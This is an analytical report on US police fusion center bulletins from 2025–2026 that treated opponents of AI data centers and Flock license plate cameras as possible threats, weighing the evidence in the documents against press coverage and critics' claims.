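Even if every rule allowed the police to use complaints about utility bills as an indicator, they would learn almost nothing from the complaints. This is because of the base rate, which is how common something is in the population. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose a region has one million adults, and 10 of them are prepared to attack a data center. A person picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being one of the 10. Suppose also that all 10 complain about utility bills, and so do 70 percent of the other adults. If police look at everyone who complains, they will look at about 700,000 people. Each of them has a 1 in 70,000 chance of being one of the 10, so the indicator barely changes the odds.

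The important measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the behavior is among violent people than among peaceful ones. For the complaints, it is 100 percent divided by 70 percent, or about 1.4. The table compares complaints with two other kinds of behavior, again with invented numbers.

| Behavior | Violent people who do it | Peaceful people who do it | Total police would look at | Chance that one of them is violent |
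|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complains about utility bills | 10 of 10 | 70 percent | about 700,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Shares a call for a boycott or protest | 8 of 10 | 5 percent | about 50,000 | about 1 in 6,250 |
| Threatens a particular site | 5 of 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 1 in 3 |

In this example, people who share a protest call are 16 times as likely to be violent as the average resident, but police would still have to look into about 6,250 of them for each one who was dangerous. Looking only at people who threaten a particular site would narrow the search to about 15, which a police department can handle, but it would miss the five attackers who made no threat. The exact figures matter little. Even if the region had 100 potential attackers instead of 10, a person who complained about bills would have only a 1 in 7,000 chance of being one.

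The indicators were supposed to show when the threat to the whole area was increasing, so a police analyst could fairly object that the bulletin was not meant for screening individuals. But the same problem comes up when the indicators are applied to disputes instead of people. Suppose there are 1,000 local disputes over data centers, five of which lead to an attack, and that people complain loudly about utility bills in all five and in 900 of the others. Hearing those complaints raises the estimated chance of an attack from 5 in 1,000 to about 5.5 in 1,000, too small an increase to justify changing a patrol schedule.

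The complaints were also likely to increase for reasons unrelated to violence. In September 2025, voters in a poll for the news site Heatmap were evenly divided on a data center near their home. Nine months later, about seven in ten were strongly opposed, according to the column in The Philadelphia Inquirer. An officer who followed the bulletin's list would have seen more of the warning signs in most of the country in the six months after it came out, simply because more people opposed data centers.

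Research on terrorism supports the general point. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,108 members of the public about risk factors and compared the results with data on 125 lone-actor terrorists, who had carried out or planned an attack. The terrorists more often had attitudes that supported crime or violence, and contact with extremism. But stressful circumstances were more common among the general public, and no single factor predicted violent extremism.

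Clemmow and colleagues also explain how analysts come to expect too much violence. Most research on risk factors looks only at extremists, and an earlier review had found just six studies with a control group. If every attacker in a study had a grievance, a grievance will look like a warning sign, even if many people who never attack anyone have one too. The survey used an online panel, which may not represent the public well, and had no questions about data centers. But its results suggest that police would do better to look for support for violence than for opposition to a construction project.

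### The police reply and Hetznecker's criticism

Sergeant Eric Gripp, a police spokesperson, declined to discuss the bulletin or to say whether the police were still monitoring what people wrote about data centers. In a statement, he said officers at the center routinely analyze publicly available information to identify threats to infrastructure, businesses, major events and communities. He said their assessments provide "situational awareness" and do not describe lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. He added that the center respects people's right to express opinions and advocate peacefully.

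Gripp was right that calling something an indicator is different from calling it a crime, but his statement did not address the main objection. The analysts told officers across the country to treat boycott appeals and complaints about bills as signs of a growing threat from extremists, and an officer can act on that advice without believing that anyone has broken the law. Gripp neither defended the list nor withdrew it. Police do have good reasons to read public posts, and the Philadelphia department has spoken openly about using social media to prevent looting and gun violence.

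Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told The Intercept that opposition to data centers reflects "legitimate, popular political concerns" and that the bulletin made protected activity look like a breeding ground for something sinister. The bulletin's list of indicators supports this criticism. He also feared that more police scrutiny would discourage people from discussing how data centers affect their communities.

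Hetznecker thought the mention of nuclear material cast doubt on the quality of the center's sources. He called it an apparent effort to "hype up the threat where there may be no threat at all". His criticism of the sources is fair, because the analysts seem to have offered no evidence that anyone could get such material. But his suggestion that there may have been no threat goes too far, because people had written about burning down data centers and some had discussed a particular site. Most were probably not serious, but police cannot know that without checking.

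He made a broader accusation to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying the police were trying to "demonize community opposition" on behalf of corporate interests. The published evidence does not show that motive. The news reports do not describe a request from Amazon or any other developer, and analysts writing about a new subject with little information could have produced the same list without wanting to help anyone. Pennsylvania's 2010 drilling bulletins gave better grounds for such a suspicion because they went to gas companies.

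Karen Feridun, who founded a Facebook group called Pennsylvania Data Center Resistance, said activists saw the monitoring as an attempt to intimidate them. She said she was not surprised, because police had also spied on her campaign against fracking in the 2010s. "The more they try to silence us, the louder we'll get," she told the columnist at The Philadelphia Inquirer. An experienced organizer may well respond that way, but someone considering a first meeting might stay home, and a reporter would be unlikely to hear about it.

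### Whether police kept files on residents

The bulletin shows that analysts summarized public posts by unnamed people for other agencies. The sources they listed don't establish how they found the posts, some of which may have come from DHS reports rather than the center's own searches. This supports a narrower claim than the one in The Intercept, whose headline says the police were "tracking" First Amendment activity and whose article describes Americans who criticize data centers as "falling under police surveillance".

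Neither news report describes a list of opponents, a file on a named resident or an attempt to identify the people who commented on the sabotage meme. They also do not mention officers attending meetings undercover, as happened in Phoenix in 2011, or police treating a protest differently because of the bulletin. The number of officers who read the bulletin is not known.

Such files may still exist, since a center would normally keep them separate from its bulletins. The 2013 privacy policy allows the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center to keep tips that fall short of reasonable suspicion, and to hold an unconfirmed tip for a year while staff check it. The center could have recorded the comments about Berwick this way without breaking its rules, and that might have been sensible given what the analysts thought people were discussing.

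A resident would have difficulty finding out whether the center holds information about them. The policy has a procedure for complaints about inaccurate terrorism-related information, but the committee that handles complaints will not confirm this unless the law requires it.

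## May 2026: the fusion center documents reported by WIRED

Shortly before The Intercept published the Philadelphia bulletin, the technology magazine WIRED reported on a much larger collection of documents. Its reporter, Daniel Boguslaw, had more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers around the country. According to *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*, an article in the right-wing magazine The New American, WIRED saw in them "a national shift" toward surveillance of a broad new category of people and activities.

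Analysts outside Philadelphia were evidently also writing about opposition to data centers. Some outlets that retold WIRED's story claimed that the FBI had started to treat criticism of AI as terrorism, but none of the published quotations supports that claim.

### Where the documents came from

Accounts differ on how WIRED got the documents. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* and the gaming site Attack of the Fanboy call them leaked. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried* and Brown's (2026) column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism*, report only that WIRED obtained them.

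Boguslaw did not make clear how he got the documents when he discussed the story on a podcast episode, Unruly Subjects' *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*. He said he had "received" documents, and he mentioned confidential sources while talking about companies' access to federal agencies. The host praised him for gathering documents "slowly, painstakingly, expensively", which could describe either records requests or work with sources. Reporters have used public records requests to get similar documents, including the fusion center bulletins on critics of license plate cameras described in 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts*.

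The websites that called the documents "leaked" therefore seem to have assumed it, and we can safely say only that WIRED obtained unpublished documents. How WIRED obtained them affects what may be missing, since a leaker chooses which documents to pass on and an agency answering a records request chooses what to black out. Either way, the collection may not be typical of what fusion centers write.

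The documents are probably genuine. The FBI commented on the story without disputing them, and none of the accounts mentions a denial by another agency.

The documents' contents are harder to judge. The New American reported that Boguslaw posted screenshots of some documents in his Substack newsletter, but it didn't specify which ones. Gizmodo, Brown, The New American, Tom's Hardware and Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* together quote fewer than 150 words from the government reports, none of them from a DHS or FBI document, although the collection includes documents from both. Otherwise they paraphrase the reports, often by rewording WIRED's paraphrase.

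It is also unclear how many of the 1,000 pages concern technology. Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects that documents he received show the FBI tracking people who oppose immigration raids. He also recalled a report that reached DHS about children using water bottles to pretend to urinate on a school sign. Since police may report incidents this minor, the appearance of a town hall or protest in a report does not prove that anyone considered it a serious threat.

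The table sorts the main items by author and shows how much of each the press accounts quote.

| Item | Author | Words quoted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of who might target data centers | Western Pennsylvania fusion center | Two sentences |
| Warning about extremists and data centers, with a list of suspicious behaviors | Northern Virginia fusion center | A few phrases, including the five behaviors |
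| Report on protests and other events | Northern Virginia fusion center | Names of events only |
| Monitoring of town halls and budget meetings | Several fusion centers, unnamed | None |
| Bulletins on a chat server and a video | SITE Intelligence, a private company | At most the label "neo-Luddite" |
| Invitation to a lecture on anti-technology extremism | Not stated | None |
| Report on "anti-tech violent extremism" | New York City police | One sentence |

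### Western Pennsylvania's list of attackers

The Western Pennsylvania All Hazards Fusion Center is in Pittsburgh, according to Atlas of Surveillance's *Western Pennsylvania All Hazards Fusion Center*. Its analysts wrote that "adversarial actors" might target data centers in the United States. They named state-sponsored entities, criminal groups, and extremists "such as homegrown violent extremists or environmental extremists". In federal usage, a homegrown violent extremist is someone in the United States inspired by a foreign terrorist group but acting without its direction.

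This list does not include residents who complain about noise or electricity bills. The phrase "environmental extremists" still deserves some suspicion, especially in Pennsylvania, where the 2010 drilling bulletins used it for opponents of fracking. The two published sentences do not define the phrase, so readers cannot tell from them whether the Pittsburgh analysts used it more carefully.

In the other quoted sentence, the analysts warned that "these actors" could use data centers for "activities like cryptocurrency mining", or work through front companies to gain access to American data. Criminals steal computing power to produce cryptocurrency, and a foreign government might rent servers under a false name. But an environmental extremist is unlikely to want to mine cryptocurrency, because it uses enormous amounts of electricity. The analysts grouped these different people together, so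 a data center operator could not tell from this sentence whether to build a better fence or check its customers more carefully.

The analysts wrote that these people "may" attack, which could be said of almost any large facility. Without the rest of the assessment, readers cannot tell whether the analysts had evidence of a particular danger or were listing possibilities. The two sentences read like a general description of risks to infrastructure, and neither mentions protest.

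### Northern Virginia and the photographer

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and at least one person has allegedly tried to blow one up. Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* reports that police arrested Seth Pendley over that plot in 2021 and that he is now in prison. The Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center therefore had better reason than most fusion centers to warn about attacks.

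Its analysts wrote about "anti-government, anti-authority violent extremists" who might target data centers and other infrastructure. Computing adds that the analysts had in mind extremists influenced by conspiracy theories, who might carry out surveillance or "pre-operational planning" around technology sites. They listed five kinds of suspicious behavior:

- "expressed/implied threat"
- "observation/surveillance"
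- "photography"
- "testing/probing of security"
- "attempted intrusion"

Critics said in Computing and WIRED that peaceful protesters often do some of these things, which is true of photography and observation. A resident might photograph trucks at a building site to show the county board how much dust they raise. But all five items on the center's list closely match categories in the national standard for suspicious activity reports, which police have applied to bridges, stadiums and power plants for years, so the center did not invent the list for critics of technology.

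Under that standard, photography and observation are not suspicious without additional facts. An officer who sees someone photographing trucks has no grounds for a report, but might have them if the person returned several nights in a row to photograph the locks and the guards' shift changes. The published phrases do not show whether the Virginia analysts reminded officers of this rule. If they left it out, the criticism is much stronger, because an officer might treat any photography as suspicious.

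The New American argues that even a strongly worded objection at a town hall could end up in a police "threat" stream. An officer could misread angry words, but an objection to a zoning change is not an "expressed/implied threat," and the magazine gives no example of police reporting such an objection.

### Protests, a party and public meetings

According to Brown, a March report by the same Virginia center covered several "Tesla Takedown" protests, which opposed Elon Musk's role in the US government, and an event called the "Break Up With Tech Rager". Eject Elbit, a group that campaigns against investment in the Israeli weapons manufacturer Elbit, sponsored the latter event.

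Brown does not give the year of the report. In a column from May 2026, "March" would normally mean March 2026, but the Tesla protests were largest in March 2025. If the report is from 2025, it predates most of the organized opposition to data centers.

The center had some reason to pay attention to the Tesla protests, since people had vandalized Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025. That could justify telling police where a large crowd would gather near a dealership. Without a specific threat, which none of the accounts mentions, it is much harder to see a public safety reason for including the Elbit event. The center seems to have listed political events because they were easy to find, as with the yoga classes in Boston's Occupy bulletins.

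WIRED, rather than the Virginia analysts, may have grouped these events under hostility to technology. In the passage Brown quotes, WIRED describes them as "related to critical views on technology". A campaign against an arms company is mainly about war, and the analysts may have listed it under another heading or none.

The finding most relevant to the data center dispute is the least documented. According to Gizmodo, several fusion centers were tracking town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers. Attack of the Fanboy reports that fusion centers across the country were also monitoring protests against data centers. Neither account names these fusion centers or quotes what they wrote.

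Without those details, "monitoring" could mean ordinary planning, such as telling the county police that 400 people are expected at a hearing in a room that holds 150. It could also mean recording which groups spoke and what they demanded, which would be hard to defend unless someone had threatened violence. Meetings about data centers have sometimes become tense. Police have made arrests at some in California and New Jersey, according to Computing. Tom's Hardware mentions that police arrested one person for speaking a few seconds past the time limit, which suggests strict enforcement of meeting rules more than a dangerous crowd.

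### Material from outside the centers

Some of the items came from outside the fusion centers. SITE Intelligence, a private company that follows extremists online, sells its findings to law enforcement and other customers. In January 2025 it sent bulletins about a "neo-Luddite" server on the chat platform Discord. (The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.) SITE reported that conversations there had turned violent and that one user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants.

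A call to attack power plants is reasonable to pass on to police, although a single anonymous post is weak evidence of a plan. Rita Katz, SITE's founder, told WIRED that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" when they reveal the mood of communities connected with real violence. She also said SITE had seen a "notable spike" in online threats calling for sabotage of data centers. That may be true, but SITE profits from demand for such warnings, and the accounts give no figures for the increase.

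SITE also flagged a video by More Perfect Union, a progressive media organization, about how a Meta data center in Georgia had affected people living nearby. According to WIRED, nothing in the video called for violence. SITE might have had a reason to mention a lawful video, such as threats in the comments, but The New American's account doesn't include one. If SITE flagged the video only because it was critical, it was selling police information about ordinary journalism.

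Several accounts connect the WIRED documents with NSPM-7, Trump's directive on political violence. But SITE's Discord bulletins came out eight months before he signed it, so police were already receiving material about hostility to technology.

Fusion centers also circulated an invitation to a lecture by Mauro Lubrano, the University of Bath researcher who had objected to calling the April attackers lone wolves. In a book, Lubrano describes followers of Theodore Kaczynski, German anarchists, Mexican eco-extremists and the neo-fascist Terrorgram Collective as distinct but connected parts of an anti-technology movement. The invitation is weak evidence of surveillance, since police attend lectures on many subjects, but it shows that the idea of a separate anti-technology threat was spreading among analysts.

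Boguslaw told Unruly Subjects that he found the story partly by noticing this idea among researchers, because officials often take their cues from them. Lubrano, who shares some of Boguslaw's concern, told WIRED that violence against technology is unacceptable, but that governments should not use it as an excuse for "silencing those who are critical of the current trajectory".

Lubrano (2026) developed the argument in *A Silent Escalation*, three weeks after the first reports about WIRED's story. He wants companies and governments to protect data centers, executives and researchers, and he wants police to break up violent networks. But he writes that much of the opposition to data centers has been nonviolent and concerns their social and environmental effects. He thinks officials should talk with these critics, because treating them as a security problem would confirm what the most radical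 groups already say about the authorities.

Lubrano cites real cases that police have reason to worry about, several of them in Europe. Early in 2026, for example, a group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. His claim that such violence is rising steadily is less convincing, because he acknowledges that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of the attacks. Without one, it is hard to tell a real increase from greater attention after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

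Another document, an intelligence note from April 2026, came from the Capitol Police, who protect Congress. It was about recent threats and attacks "likely linked to grievances concerning data centers". The Capitol Police sent it to police organizations and fusion centers across the country, apparently in response to the shooting at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis. Boguslaw gave the note to Ken Klippenstein, an independent journalist.

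The note acknowledged that its authors were not investigating any threats to members of Congress over data centers. It quoted one social media user who warned that if politicians kept voting for data centers, people would "express ourselves via violence over words", and another who wrote that threatening politicians was "logical". It concluded that neither comment was an actionable threat.

Klippenstein describes the note as spying on public opposition. That is too strong for these two examples, which are about violence against politicians, because watching for such posts is part of the Capitol Police's job. His criticism fits the rest of the note better. A page of it is about threats against Altman, who is not a member of Congress, and it lists worries about energy costs, job losses and the environment without explaining why a police officer needs to know about them. Still, an officer who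 read it would learn that there was no known threat to Congress, which is more useful than a vague prediction of escalation.

### The New York police report

The phrase in the story's headlines came from the New York City police's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau. The bureau is part of a single police department, not a fusion center, but WIRED's collection includes its report alongside documents from the centers.

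Its analysts wrote that over the next five years, the "chaotic atmosphere" created by new AI technology might set off large protests, which could turn into civil unrest and "anti-tech violent extremist activity". They thought this especially likely in large cities such as New York.

For this to happen, AI would first have to cause chaos, the chaos would have to bring out large crowds, and the crowds would have to turn violent. The analysts presented mass protest as the route to extremist violence, although they did not claim that any of this was certain, and the sentence does not describe protesters as extremists. This route does not fit the recent cases well. The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco both took place at night, away from any demonstration, so police who concentrated on large protests would probably have missed both attackers.

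The report also discussed the arrest and trial of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a small group with extreme beliefs about AI. Gizmodo notes that the group has been linked to several killings, so it was a proper subject for a counterterrorism bureau. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *US law enforcement has one domestic target in sight*, the New York analysts worried that people with "paranoid" views of AI might take inspiration from LaSota's followers. That standard is hard to apply, since some prominent AI researchers also believe the technology could wipe out humanity.

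Boguslaw objects that police are drawing conclusions about ordinary opponents of data centers from what he calls a group of about seven people. He is right that the LaSota case is not evidence about residents worried about water. But the published sentence from New York is about unrest caused by AI in general and does not mention data centers, so it does not show that police drew such conclusions.

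WIRED found no mention of "anti-tech violent extremism" in the public DHS and FBI guides to domestic extremism. The label may be new, or it may have been used earlier in unpublished documents. It would affect how analysts sort information, though it does not create a crime or give police new powers. An analyst can file a firebombing, a Discord joke and a rowdy hearing under the label, and someone who later counts the entries may conclude that a movement is growing.

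There is little evidence so far that the label has spread. Of the passages quoted in the five fuller accounts, only the New York sentence uses it. The centers in Western Pennsylvania and Northern Virginia wrote about environmental and anti-government extremists, which are much older federal categories.

### The FBI's reply and the critics

The FBI told WIRED and Gizmodo that it investigates "individuals who commit or intend to commit violence" and other criminal activity that is a federal crime or threatens national security. It had no further comment. DHS and the New York bureau did not immediately respond to Gizmodo.

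The FBI's statement covers its investigations, which most of the complaints were not about. A fusion center can circulate a list of protests without anyone opening an investigation, and the FBI did not say whether it considered such lists appropriate.

The press quoted Spencer Reynolds, senior counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, more than any other critic. Reynolds argues that agencies have long treated protest, or "simply having strong opinions", as a step toward violence, and that these documents continue the habit. The Philadelphia list of indicators closely fits that description because it included complaints about utility bills. The New York forecast fits it in part. The Western Pennsylvania sentences do not, because they concern spies, criminals and extremists.

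Reynolds also calls suspicious activity reports "incredibly unreliable" and says they let officers bring in their own biases. Only a small share of past reports helped an FBI investigation, which supports this criticism. However, most of the items WIRED described are bulletins and assessments, which have different weaknesses. The criticism applies most directly to the Virginia list, because officers who follow it will produce more of these reports, including some about people with cameras.

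Reynolds argues that companies such as SITE try to extract intelligence from anonymous posts full of jokes and slang, and often end up recording people's opinions on controversial subjects. The More Perfect Union video is a good example. Reynolds expects more surveillance and "criminalization" of people who oppose the industry. More surveillance is plausible given what happened to Occupy and Black Lives Matter, but none of the accounts describes police charging anyone because of these documents.

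Brown agrees that giving this work to the FBI and DHS could endanger free speech, but puts much of the blame for anti-technology feeling on politicians. Brown argues that both parties have spent years accusing technology companies of causing harms such as teenage suicide and sex trafficking. These accusations may have made some Americans more hostile to Silicon Valley, but they do less to explain the fight over data centers, where opponents talk mostly about water, energy and the cost of living. Brown also accepts that it is "not absurd" to fear vandalism or violence.

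Boguslaw suspects that companies have encouraged the new attention. He told Unruly Subjects that corporations have direct channels to the FBI and DHS. He also said that the investor Kevin O'Leary had publicly claimed to have told federal law enforcement that opponents of his planned Utah data center were a front for China. The published passages do not show that any fusion center wrote a report at a company's request.

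### How the story grew

Much of the later coverage did not distinguish between monitoring an event and calling the people there extremists. Attack of the Fanboy opened one article by saying that the FBI and DHS had a new domestic target, "people who express critical views about artificial intelligence". Techdirt's *Feds Begin Targeting ‘Anti-Technology Extremists’* (2026) accused the federal government of trying to label much of one side of the debate as extreme in the way terrorists are. However, the most quoted warnings came from a city police department and from fusion centers run by states and localities.

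The clearest error is in da Costa's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*, published by Gadget Review. The headline has no basis in the FBI's statement or in any quoted document. Da Costa also writes that fusion centers monitor groups opposing data centers "across 42 states". The number almost certainly comes from Data Center Watch, which WIRED had cited for its finding that opposition groups existed in 42 states. Da Costa seems to have treated the number of states with opposition groups as the number where police monitor them.

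Boguslaw has also sometimes gone further than the quoted evidence. On Unruly Subjects, he said that agencies were coming to see average Americans who are unhappy with AI as a potential security threat on a par with jihadists and neo-Nazis. He was more careful in an interview with the journalist Chris Hedges, saying that the new categories "could include" a rowdy student at a protest or a senior citizen at a city council meeting. That is a fair worry about how police might use a vague label, but no published passage shows an agency classifying such a person as an extremist.

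He also told Unruly Subjects that the government's strongest tool is fear, and that people should keep organizing whether or not anyone is watching. If he is right, exaggerated headlines can do some of the same damage as surveillance, because a resident who believes the FBI regards criticism of AI as terrorism may stay away from the next hearing.

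## June to December 2026: bulletins on license plate camera critics, and oversight

During the summer of 2026, several fusion centers warned police about opponents of Flock Safety, a company that sells automated license plate readers (ALPRs), roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and read their plates. People in many states were smashing the cameras, so the analysts had much firmer evidence of crime than the Philadelphia center had for data centers. But their bulletins also listed public meetings.

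Police can search billions of ALPR records for details such as someone's route to work or a new bumper sticker, according to The Appeal. About 90 American cities had dropped Flock by July 2026, the Colorado Times Recorder (2026) reported in an article that openly sides with the cameras' critics. Will Freeman, one of the best-known critics, started DeFlock in 2024 as a map on which volunteers mark the cameras' locations. People also use "DeFlock" loosely for local campaigns that ask councils to cancel their Flock contracts.

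### How the warnings reached New Mexico

Daniel Boguslaw, who reported the WIRED story, had published the first of these bulletins by July. 404 Media then requested records from New Mexico's fusion center and, shortly before August 16, published warnings the center had received from the Central Florida Intelligence Exchange, the North Florida Fusion eXchange, the Wisconsin and Colorado fusion centers, and the New Jersey State Police. 404 Media counts four briefings but names five issuing bodies, so the number of briefings is unclear. Colorado is the only one of the four states that borders New Mexico.

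On June 25, campus police at the University of South Florida stopped a driver and found a device "that could be used to identify the locations of Flock cameras". The stop appears in a bulletin that 404 Media attributes to Wisconsin's fusion center "via" the Northeast Florida Fusion Center. It is unclear which center wrote the passage, but analysts in Wisconsin and New Mexico read it.

According to the bulletin, further investigation showed that the driver was active in the DeFlock movement and had written software to find weaknesses in internet-connected devices. Such software has legitimate uses in security research but could also help someone break into a camera. The quoted passage mentions no arrest, charge or damaged camera. It goes further than any published passage about data centers, because police had looked into one person's activism and analysts then circulated the findings.

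The New Jersey State Police sent their document to a "nationwide ALPR working group and state fusion centers". The New Mexico files also included a summary of a 404 Media article about DeFlock. Someone had sent the summary to an email list for FBI headquarters staff. Analysts normally read the news, but an article that reaches them through the FBI can look like FBI intelligence.

### Broken cameras and town halls

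Police faced real vandalism of license plate cameras. In Minnesota, the Edina police released reports of six incidents, according to Police1's *Law enforcement agencies report widespread ALPR vandalism* (2026). In one, from May 2025, an officer found a camera and its solar panel battered with something like a baseball bat, and an obscene anti-Flock message sprayed on a nearby pumphouse. Vandals also disabled two cameras in Plymouth, Minnesota. In Suffolk, Virginia, a man is accused of destroying 13 cameras.

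Nobody seems to have a reliable national count of the vandalism. 404 Media put the total at a few dozen, and the Colorado Times Recorder found reports from 23 states in a single month, though both could be right. Flock told 404 Media that it had seen "few reports of vandalism", but it has a reason to play down the problem, because cities may hesitate to keep cameras that cost $800 each to replace. On July 14 the company advertised a plan that covers such repairs for an annual fee.

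In a bulletin dated July 28, the North Florida analysts listed seven cases of damaged or missing cameras in Florida. They also described a video in which a man who says he used to work for Flock explains how to disable a camera without being caught. They predicted more vandalism of cameras, poles and solar panels in northern Florida. This warning is useful because it tells officers which crime to expect and where, and recent incidents support it.

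The same analysts noted that 11 Florida cities had signed up for DeFlock's National Week of Action, from August 16 to 22. The organizers planned town halls, information sessions and marches. The analysts wrote that "in addition to DeFlock's call to action, other online groups and individuals" were encouraging people to destroy cameras. An officer could easily take this to mean that DeFlock had also called for destroying cameras. If people had damaged cameras during earlier DeFlock events, the analysts would have had a reason to list the dates, but 404 Media describes no such case.

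In Colorado, analysts had direct evidence about one person, an Instagram user who posted daily videos of himself taking down cameras "until they're all gone". They also wrote that people were using DeFlock to find and destroy cameras. This is plausible. The Washington Examiner's *Leftist vandals bent on destroying Flock cameras that pose ‘danger for radicals’* reports that anarchist posts against Flock refer readers to open-source camera maps. But residents can also use DeFlock to show the council how many cameras their city has.

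The Colorado analysts did not always distinguish people who map cameras from people who vandalize them. They reported that a neo-Nazi group had begun recruiting people to sabotage cameras but had since lost momentum. From this they concluded that violent extremists "are also pursuing DeFlock efforts". DeFlock does not organize sabotage, and 404 Media found no indication in the document that neo-Nazis had damaged a camera.

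### What DeFlock and Flock replied

One of the bulletins Boguslaw published described DeFlock as encouraging supporters to destroy cameras and cover their license plates. Freeman told 404 Media that DeFlock has never called for either, and that some of the activity in the bulletins came from accounts using its name without permission. He has an interest in saying so, but none of the published passages quotes DeFlock itself calling for damage, and an analyst could have checked DeFlock's website in a few minutes.

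Freeman is less convincing about when the vandalism began. He said it "wasn't much of a thing until like a month ago", but the Edina attack happened more than a year earlier, and the Washington Examiner describes a March 2025 anarchist manual on disabling Flock cameras. He may well be right that the attacks became much more common in the summer of 2026.

Flock's spokesperson condemned the damage and added that people have "every right to make their voices heard". Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, has been much harsher about critics, calling DeFlock a "terroristic organization" in an interview with Forbes. In a December 2025 email, he told police customers that they and Flock were "under coordinated attack" by activists who were turning public records requests into a weapon. Stanley, a policy analyst at the ACLU, objected that Flock does not accept that its critics are acting in good faith.

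The published documents do not show that Langley's views influenced any fusion center. But the bulletins Boguslaw published advised police to report "unusual inquiries about ALPRs", and much of the campaigners' work is asking about ALPRs. An officer who took the advice literally could report a resident for requesting a copy of the city's contract. The bulletins' advice to increase patrols near the cameras and report vandalism to a fusion center is much easier to defend.

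Some fusion centers also have a stake in the dispute because they use the cameras. Records released to Inadvertent, a news outlet, show that the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center searched the city of Santa Ana's Flock system on behalf of federal and out-of-state agencies. California law prohibits sharing the data with either. A center can still report fairly on people who want to remove cameras it relies on, but police reading its bulletins should know that it uses them.

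### Orange County's warning about council meetings

In July the Orange County Intelligence Assessment Center in California told police in a bulletin that city council meetings on Flock "may be viewed by extremists as a desirable target", Koebler reported in *Cops Warned to Look for ‘Suspicious Behavior’ From People Opposing Flock* (2026), published by 404 Media on October 21. The center's analysts also wrote that they had found "no specific and credible threats" and no public information "indicating extremist involvement".

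In the line about extremists, the analysts were warning that someone might attack a meeting, not calling the residents who attend it extremists. But any crowded public meeting could be a target, and the analysts gave no reason to think a meeting about Flock was in more danger than any other.

The six-page bulletin lists "excessive clothing", loitering, unattended bags, and "unusual questions or behavior" as things officers should look for, according to Cybernews' *Police warned to watch people opposing Flock cameras at public meetings*. An unattended bag is worth checking anywhere, but unusual questions are a poor warning sign at a council meeting, where residents come to question officials.

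The analysts' list of possible "public safety risks" included overcrowding, traffic, scuffles and threats against officials, which police ordinarily plan for. It also included "media presence" and "social media amplification"; the analysts explained that minor disputes can spread quickly online. This may embarrass a city, but it doesn't endanger anyone. The analysts added that the Los Angeles police's decision to drop Flock could increase turnout and put "additional public pressure on City Council members". Police need to plan for turnout, but political pressure on a council is not a police matter.

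Bot Mutiny's *Orange County Fusion Center Warned Police to Watch Anti-Flock Council Meetings* (2026) quotes the center's closing statement that it reports on protected activities only "for operational planning", to keep demonstrators and the public safe. That purpose fits the advice on crowds and parking, but not the items about publicity.

The file name of the copy that 404 Media posted includes "event-rfi" and "flock-out-of-costa". "RFI" usually means "request for information", and "Costa" is probably Costa Mesa, a city in Orange County. A local police department may have asked about one event and received something close to a standard checklist. That would make the bulletin less alarming than the headline and explain why so much of it could apply to any heated meeting.

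Koebler mistakenly calls the center federal. He also presents the bulletin alongside a series of what he considers illegal arrests at council meetings. In one case, 404 Media's *Flock* page, which collects its coverage of the company, reports that police arrested two people at a meeting on Flock in Springfield, Missouri. The coverage does not connect these arrests to any bulletin, and Bot Mutiny notes that no police department is known to have acted on the Orange County warning.

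### Comparison with the data center bulletin

The table compares three of the camera bulletins with the Philadelphia bulletin on data centers, based on the passages that reporters have quoted or described.

| Bulletin | Evidence of a threat | Lawful activity mentioned | Known recipients | Advice to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia, December 2025 (data centers) | Online posts about sabotage | Boycott calls, protests, complaints about utility bills | Agencies across the country | Watch for four indicators |
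| Colorado, summer 2026 (cameras) | Videos of a man disabling cameras; a neo-Nazi recruiting effort | Mapping cameras | New Mexico's center | None quoted |
| North Florida, July 2026 (cameras) | Seven incidents in Florida; an instructional video | A week of meetings and marches | New Mexico's center | Stay alert near cameras |
| Orange County, July 2026 (council meetings) | None | Turnout, chanting, press coverage | Police in California | Look for bags, loitering and unusual questions |

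The North Florida analysts could cite damage to the equipment they were writing about, which the Philadelphia analysts apparently could not. The Florida analysts still included lawful politics, and the vandalism seems to have given them a reason to write about the whole campaign, including people who had broken nothing. Police could have protected the cameras just as well with a list of incidents, without the list of cities holding town halls.

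The possible harm is also very different. Destroying a license plate camera is a crime that costs a city or Flock about $800, but it rarely endangers anyone. An attack on a data center could injure workers or interrupt services that many people use. A fusion center can therefore justify warning about attacks on data centers with weaker evidence than it would need to warn about damage to cameras.

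The Orange County analysts came closest to the Philadelphia approach, because they too admitted knowing of no specific threat and then gave police a list of things to watch for. The Philadelphia analysts had also warned that three planned data centers could become targets of future protests, according to The Intercept (2026). "Target" is a poor word for the site of a protest because the same bulletin also uses it to mean the object of an attack.

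### "Anti-surveillance extremism"

In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of ‘Terrorism’*, an interview with Hedges about his reporting, Boguslaw said that a new label, "anti-surveillance extremism," was spreading along with the bulletins. He suggested that it could cover anyone involved in the response to Flock's cameras.

He did not name a document that uses the term, and it does not appear in the published passages from Florida, Wisconsin, Colorado or Orange County. The Colorado analysts applied the older federal category of domestic violent extremists to neo-Nazis. Boguslaw has seen many unpublished reports, so the term may well appear in some of them. Without a document, it is impossible to tell whether an agency defined the term as requiring violence.

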